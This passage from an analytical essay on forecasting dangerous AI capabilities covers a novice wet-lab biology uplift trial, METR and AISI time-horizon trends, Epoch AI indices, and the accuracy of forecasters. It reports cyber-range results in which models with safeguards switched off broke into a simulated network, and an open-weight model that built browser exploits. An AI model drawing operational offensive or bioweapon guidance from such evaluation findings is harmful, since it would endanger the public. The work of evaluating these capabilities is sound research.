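| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

Four people with AI completed all three core tasks, as did five without it. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also had higher completion rates at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. These results make a very large effect unlikely but a modest one quite possible.

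These figures can also be used to check whether success at one task is independent of success at the others. Active Site describes the chance of completing all three core tasks as the product of the chances for each. That gives 0.69 × 0.16 × 0.18 = 2% for the group with AI and 1.2% for the other group, or two or three people in total, but nine people completed all three. Part of the gap arises because participants had to succeed at growing cells before they could try to produce a virus, so anyone who produced a virus had already completed the cell-growing task. Leaving that task out of the multiplication raises the expected number to about four. The rest of the gap may be luck, but it would also be expected if careful or talented people tend to do well at everything.

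Hong and colleagues allowed for dependence between the tasks when they planned the trial. From pilot work, they expected people without AI to succeed at the three tasks 53%, 58.5% and 42% of the time. Multiplying these gives a 13% chance of completing all three. They assumed a correlation of 0.4 between growing cells and producing a virus, which raised the figure to 18.8%. The actual figure was 6.6%, mainly because assembling DNA and producing a virus were far harder than the pilot had suggested. Correcting for dependence did little good because the estimates for the individual tasks were so far off.

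### What the forecasters expected

Before the results were known, 77 people predicted them, including 30 "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports the median forecasts for completing all three core tasks.

| Group | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
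| Virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' predictions were furthest from the actual success rates, perhaps because the virologists had forgotten how hard their work is for a beginner. But they expected AI to raise the success rate by only a third, while the superforecasters expected AI to double it.

So experts underestimated AI on the troubleshooting test and overestimated how much it would help in the laboratory. Both errors could come from believing that answering expert questions takes much the same ability as doing the work. Someone who believes this will expect AI to pass the test late and to be very useful once it does.

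### Was hands-on skill the missing step?

The natural explanation is that the experts overlooked tacit knowledge, the physical and perceptual skill that people gain through practice. Some of the evidence fits this, as both groups rated YouTube, where they could watch people work, as more helpful than any single AI model. Professional scientists seem to have had a similar experience. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that researchers use AI a lot but that it helps them less in the laboratory.

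The results for individual tasks fit less well. Hong and colleagues had expected novices to find growing cells difficult, because it depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether the cells are healthy, but more than half of those without AI managed it. AI also helped more with this task than with any other. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 80% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 63% of those without it.

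Hands-on skill can also be divided into parts. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak estimate in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. Diagnosing a failure that no manual describes takes years of experience. They argue that lumping these skills together makes the barrier look higher than it is, since the simplest harmful projects need only the basic ones. Their estimates come from their own laboratory experience rather than a trial, but the results for growing cells support them.

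*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, describes another cause, which researchers from SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and RAND found by going through participants' notebooks and AI conversations from the DNA task. Before starting lab work on this task, participants had to choose the right materials and method, which they could do entirely on a computer. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 of the 77 people with AI as requesting the right materials, but many of them had requested several options and then used the wrong ones.

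| Stage of the DNA task | People left | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned to use AI | 77 | |
| Requested materials | 60 | 78% |
| Used the right materials | 33 | 55% |
| Also used the right method | 29 | 88% |
| Succeeded | 12 | 41% |

By the original count, 12 of the 56 people who had chosen correctly succeeded, or 21%, which made laboratory skill look like the main obstacle. The new count raises that rate to 41%. If everyone who requested materials had chosen correctly and succeeded at that rate, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, because people who chose badly may also have been worse in the laboratory.

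Wrong advice from the models was a large part of the problem, but it can't be the whole explanation, since people without AI did about as well on this task. It may explain why AI gave its users no advantage on the part of the work where it should have helped most.

The experts may therefore have overlooked the skill of getting good advice out of a model and recognising bad advice. Novices often miss wrong answers that virologists can spot. Heavy users of the models were no more likely than light users to succeed at growing cells. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, adds that 40% of participants never showed the models a picture of their work, and that many people may be slow to learn how to use AI well. METR researcher Luca Righetti was one of the trial's senior authors.

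A later study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), supports this. Novices did biology tasks on a computer, and those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. But they did worse than the models alone, so they didn't get the full benefit of the models' ability. The samples were small, with ten people from non-scientific backgrounds for the written tasks and 47 with scientific training for the coding tasks.

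Anthropic tested people with more expertise in a 2026 trial of its model Claude Mythos Preview. In the trial, 33 biologists with doctorates or similar training planned virology work on paper. Those with the model scored 64%, compared with 37% for those with only the internet, though no plan was fully workable. Experts are better at catching a model's mistakes, so they may benefit before novices do. A list of the skills novices need would not show that. Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial with experts.

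OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) introduces a benchmark of 100 tasks in which models interpret raw results, including ambiguous images and failed experiments. The benchmark is closer to laboratory work than older question sets, which mostly left out this step, but it still doesn't test whether a beginner can act on the answer.

### What a second trial could settle

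The trial measured models from mid-2025, and developers released new ones while it was running. METR proposes repeating such trials about twice a year to check conclusions drawn from benchmarks. The first trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. It also left out some steps, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants did the three core tasks separately instead of using the product of one in the next.

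Expectations already differ for a repeat of the trial with 2026 models. After seeing the results, Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected 7% of people with AI to complete the core tasks in 2026, rising to 11% in 2030. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants and handle badly worded questions better, so they think a new trial could find a bigger effect. If perfect advice raised the number completing the DNA task from 12 to 25, and a third of them still finished the other two core tasks, the overall rate would be about 11%.

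In a group of 77, the difference between 7% and 11% is three people, too few to show who was right. The number who choose the right materials would be more informative. In 2025, 33 of 60 did, and that proportion should now be much higher if the models' advice has improved as much as Rodriguez and colleagues think.

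## Extending the trend, and how well it has worked

Forecasters can't extend a trend from a single laboratory trial. They have longer records for software and hacking, because a computer can run the same tests on each new model. Anyone who proposes a capability taxonomy for these fields has to show that it predicts better than extending the trend in those records.

### From task lengths to a doubling time

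The best-known record is METR's time horizon. METR times people on software tasks and gives the same tasks to AI models. For each model, it fits an S-shaped curve relating the chance of success to the logarithm of the time people took. Suppose a model succeeds at 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of five-hour tasks and 20% of 25-hour tasks. Its time horizon is then five hours at 50% success, or one hour at 80%.

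To forecast, someone takes the models that had the longest horizon when they came out, plots those horizons on a logarithmic scale against release dates, and draws a straight line. A straight line on that scale means steady doubling. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, a horizon of *H* grows after *t* months to

*H* × 2^(*t*/*d*).

The forecast depends on which years the forecaster uses. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the horizon's doubling time at about 210 days over the long run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Over a year, the long-run rate multiplies the horizon by 3.3 and the 2025 rate by 6.5.

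In January 2026 the longest measured time horizon was about five hours at 50% success. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes calculating from the long-run rate that it should reach somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. The 2025 rate would have given about 30 hours, with 2.6 doublings in the remaining 351 days. Cotra guessed 24 hours. By early March METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, so the guess allowed only one more doubling in the next ten months, and Cotra already thought it was much too low.

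The method also assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026) tested this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty for AI barely rose between tasks that take humans two minutes and tasks that take 30, so going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Progress will seem to speed up as models pass through the easy range, even if their underlying ability grows steadily.

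The human times are uncertain too. METR averages the successful attempts, but some tasks have few attempts or no successful ones. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler recalculated the results to include this uncertainty. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could change each model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that affects every task equally moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. At one doubling every four months, a factor of 2.3 shifts the forecast date by about five months.

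### One scale for many tests

Most tests last too short a time to show a long trend. Epoch AI says benchmarks tend to saturate, meaning that the best models get nearly full marks, within one to three years. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined many short records into one long one. They gave each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope α, and assumed that

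score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*))).

The researchers had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. That was enough because the benchmarks had models in common. If a model was tested on both an old benchmark and a new one, its two scores show how much harder the new one is, which helps in comparing models that were tested on only one of them.

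The calculation uses no dates. Yet when Ho and colleagues plotted the best models' capability against their release dates, it rose in a nearly straight line, by about 0.55 units a year. The table shows how this growth would change the score on an imaginary benchmark with a slope of 4.

| Year | Capability minus difficulty | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.10 | 1% |
| 1 | −0.55 | 10% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% |
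| 3 | 0.55 | 90% |
| 4 | 1.10 | 99% |

A straight line through the first two scores gives 19% for the third row. The score there is 50%, although the model's capability grew at the same rate throughout.

Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version of these numbers as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and found at launch that a five-point gain roughly matched one doubling of METR's time horizon. The index treats ability as a single quantity, which works as well as it does because of the general factor in benchmark scores. Epoch AI recalculates every score when it adds results, so old scores can change, and a forecaster who predicts an ECI score should save the version the prediction refers to.

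Ho and colleagues also checked what their method would have predicted in September 2024, and found that it would have slightly underestimated the next year's models. They chose that date as a severe test because reasoning models were about to appear, and every model that later set a record was a reasoning model. When they let the trend's slope change once, the best fit put the change in April 2024, with the yearly gain rising from 0.35 to 0.69. The reasoning models that supposedly caused the change appeared several months later, so either the date or the explanation is slightly wrong.

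Bends in a trend are hard to recognise while they are happening. When Ho and colleagues ran their detector on simulated histories with no acceleration, it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average.

### The cyber trend

*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports time horizons for hacking tasks, which require a model to find and exploit weaknesses in self-contained systems. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It reports horizons at 80% success and limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. Under those conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

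In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it estimated that the doubling time since late 2024 was 4.7 months. The last column below shows how long the horizon would take to grow from 16 minutes to eight hours (4.9 doublings) at each rate.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years | From 16 minutes to 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
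| November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times | 8 times | 39 months |
| February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times | 34 times | 23 months |

Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. If it was on the trend line, models would reach eight-hour tasks at the end of 2028 by the first estimate and in the summer of 2027 by the second. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above both trends. In the spring of 2026, Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five of the six on every attempt, and the sixth when AISI removed the token limit.

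AISI had checked whether its estimate depended too much on any one model by leaving out each earlier model in turn. The resulting doubling times ranged from 4.1 to 5.0 months, so the estimate was stable across past models, yet it still failed within months. This kind of check can detect an unusual data point but can't show that the next models will be different.

AISI said its curve was not a prediction, and how far off it was is uncertain. Only six tasks took eight hours or more, few people had been timed on them, and the longest took 12 hours, so nobody can tell from these tasks whether Mythos Preview's horizon was 12 hours or several days.

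In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI measured the same jump with a separate index of cyber ability, built from about fifteen benchmarks. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Some commentators had thought the two models were about equal, partly because some benchmark results came from an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5.

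Those benchmarks mostly measure how well a model can write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw. An attacker also has to find flaws, and Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding them in source code, so there was no trend to compare Mythos Preview with on that skill. The indirect evidence is ambiguous. In May 2026, 21 large organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had just offered companies up to $100 million in free use of its models to look for flaws, and older models might have found many of the same ones if as much money had been spent on using them. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

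Later models have continued upwards. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI's newsletter, give these scores.

| Model | Date | Cyber index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 157 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 162 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 165 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | by October 2026 | 171 |

If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the old trend in April, the trend would not have reached its level until November. By October, the best models were already six points above that level. Mythos Preview was therefore probably not an isolated jump, although Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

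The index can also help forecast when an ability will spread. The best open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run, was GLM-5.3, which scored 160. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares it with the best closed models from six or seven months earlier. If that delay holds, by about spring 2027 people will be able to download a model as good at hacking as GPT-6 Astra. GLM-5.3 is already useful to attackers. In a controlled test described in *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026), it built working exploits for six versions of the Firefox browser at about $1,000 each.

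AISI's most recent result comes from a cyber range, a simulated network in which a model has to carry out a whole attack, and doesn't extend AISI's curve. Mythos Preview had been the first model to complete an earlier range, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. AISI then spent five months on a harder range called Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that this network had stronger security and no planted way in. With their safeguards switched off, both models broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

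AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*). Success on the range went from none to all between two models from the same company, so a curve fitted to completed attacks would have given no warning.

Models that always succeed can still differ in time and cost. GPT-6 Astra typically needed 42.6 hours and $429 to break in, and GPT-6.2 Astra needed 15.4 hours and $168. Two models are too few to show a trend, but AISI could keep tracking both measures after the success rate has reached 100%.

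### Forecasters against the curve

Cyber is one field, and the misses there might have been bad luck. Todd compared a wider set of forecasts with about 18 months of progress, and the table gives the main ones. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of programming-contest problems.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
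| LiveCodeBench Pro score at the end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon (80% success) at the end of 2026 | most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI help at the end of 2025 | most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

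Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd thinks that someone who expected their six-month predictions to take between six and 18 months would have done well. Events have moved at 70% to 90% of the speed in *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers thought extreme. Yet even that scenario underestimated revenue. It gave the largest AI company $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's annual rate was about $65 billion.

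Part of the rise to 94% on FrontierMath came from repairing the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI replaced the benchmark with a second version after an audit found errors in 42% of the problems, and scores rose across the board (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Todd's forecast of 32% was still too low, because models had passed it on the original version a year early.

Most of these forecasts didn't simply extend a trend. In early 2025 Todd had two trends to choose from, a slow one from before 2024 and a faster one since, and often picked a number halfway between them. Progress followed the faster trend. Todd also read benchmark scores as if they rose in a straight line, so a move from 2% to 4% seemed trivial. On an S-shaped curve, that move represents about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. Todd corrected both habits by the end of 2025 and says the later forecasts were more accurate.

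Betting on faster progress isn't always right. In early 2025 Greenblatt saw fairly compelling reasons to expect a leap, perhaps to a time horizon of eight hours by August, because companies were greatly expanding one kind of training. Progress that year was somewhat faster than before, but the leap didn't come. In that case, extending the recent trend would have given a better forecast than the argument for a leap, even though the argument was plausible.

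Like most of the human forecasts, the mechanical ones were too low. Epoch AI's line from September 2024 was slightly low, and AISI's two cyber curves were far too low. Human judgement usually made the error larger by pulling the forecast towards older, slower progress. A forecaster who had extended only the most recent stretch of the trend would have beaten most of the people Todd scored, but that stretch is easier to choose in hindsight.

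All of this evidence also comes from one short period in which progress sped up. Any method that relies on older data will underestimate progress during a speed-up, so these misses partly share a single cause. If progress slows, the same methods will overestimate it, and so will forecasters who learned from 2026 to trust the fastest recent trend.

Forecasts about technologies other than AI have a longer record. In 2013 Fye, Mullins and colleagues checked old forecasts about many technologies against what had happened. Forecasts from quantitative methods, such as extending trends, were more accurate than those from qualitative methods, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. But a larger share of the events predicted by experts eventually happened than of those predicted by other methods. They concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will occur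 and quantitative methods are best at predicting when. They also found that forecasts were about as likely to be too early as too late, unlike recent forecasts about AI.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to the experts, because people can extend a trend only where someone has been measuring, and well-measured technologies may be easier to predict by any method. Still, the division of labour suits dangerous capabilities, where someone has to say that an ability is possible before anyone can predict when it will arrive.

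### Where curves run out

Before AI solved its first famous open problem in mathematics, the yearly count of such solutions was always zero, so extending that trend would not have predicted the one in 2026. Scores on FrontierMath were rising, but its problems have known answers, and extending a benchmark's curve doesn't show what else AI will be able to do when scores reach the top.

Once a test exists, researchers can often run it on older models and get several years of trend data at once, provided that those models are still available and score above zero. But they can't recover the warning they would have had if they had thought of the test earlier.

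Time horizons are also hard to measure when a model can do nearly all of the tasks, as Claude Opus 4.6 could. METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 12 times the bottom, or 3.6 doublings, which is more than a year of progress at one doubling every four months. The measurement could therefore hardly show whether the model was behind the trend or far ahead of it. AISI postpones this problem by limiting the tokens a model can use. Without the limit, models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon, but with it, the figures understate what an attacker with more money could do.

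METR has responded by adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that those capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The new tasks show how much results depend on which tasks testers include. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker at work that calls for judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

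Computers can check most coding tasks automatically, so these tasks are convenient for training and testing models. A trend based on them may therefore suggest that AI will be able to run a research programme sooner than it really will, because that also takes judgement. The difference can appear in the data only after someone suspects that judgement is a separate ability and collects tasks that need it.

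### Choosing what to count

The cyber forecasts also began with classification, although trend extrapolation is often presented as an alternative to it. Shevlane and colleagues named cyber-offence as a danger in 2023, and AISI later had to decide which tasks belonged to it before anyone could estimate a doubling time. Epoch AI's cyber index likewise includes many benchmarks that its general index leaves out, so someone had to group those benchmarks first.

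The choice of group affects the predicted date. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives the model 170 on a mathematics index and 164 on a software index. By Epoch AI's rough rule that five points equal one doubling of the horizon, the six-point gap is 1.2 doublings, or about five months if the horizon doubles every four months. That difference is modest, as one would expect if a general factor drives most progress. Mythos Preview's seven-month lead over the cyber trend was about the same size.

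Finer divisions can matter more than broad ones. Cyber-offence includes both finding flaws and exploiting them, but in June 2026 only exploitation had a usable trend curve. A government that read the cyber index as a measure of both might have wrongly thought it knew how fast models were improving at finding flaws.

To predict the order in which dangers will arrive, somebody must also decide what level on each curve is dangerous. Epoch AI scales its separate indices to match the general one, so scores of 170 for both hacking and mathematics don't mean the two abilities are equally close to causing harm. AISI says its trend doesn't show when AI will reach any particular threshold, or how well models would do against defended systems in the real world.

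A badly chosen test can also lead forecasters to predict the wrong order of arrival. Models matched expert virologists at troubleshooting more than a year before OpenAI rated one Critical for cyber ability, so a forecaster who compared only when models reached expert scores would probably have expected biology to become dangerous first. Both trend lines could have been accurate and still given the wrong order, because the virology test left out much of what a novice needs.

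The data on past progress is much weaker for most of the other abilities on the 2023 list. Political strategy, for example, might be improving as quickly as hacking or hardly at all, and there is no measured trend to extend.
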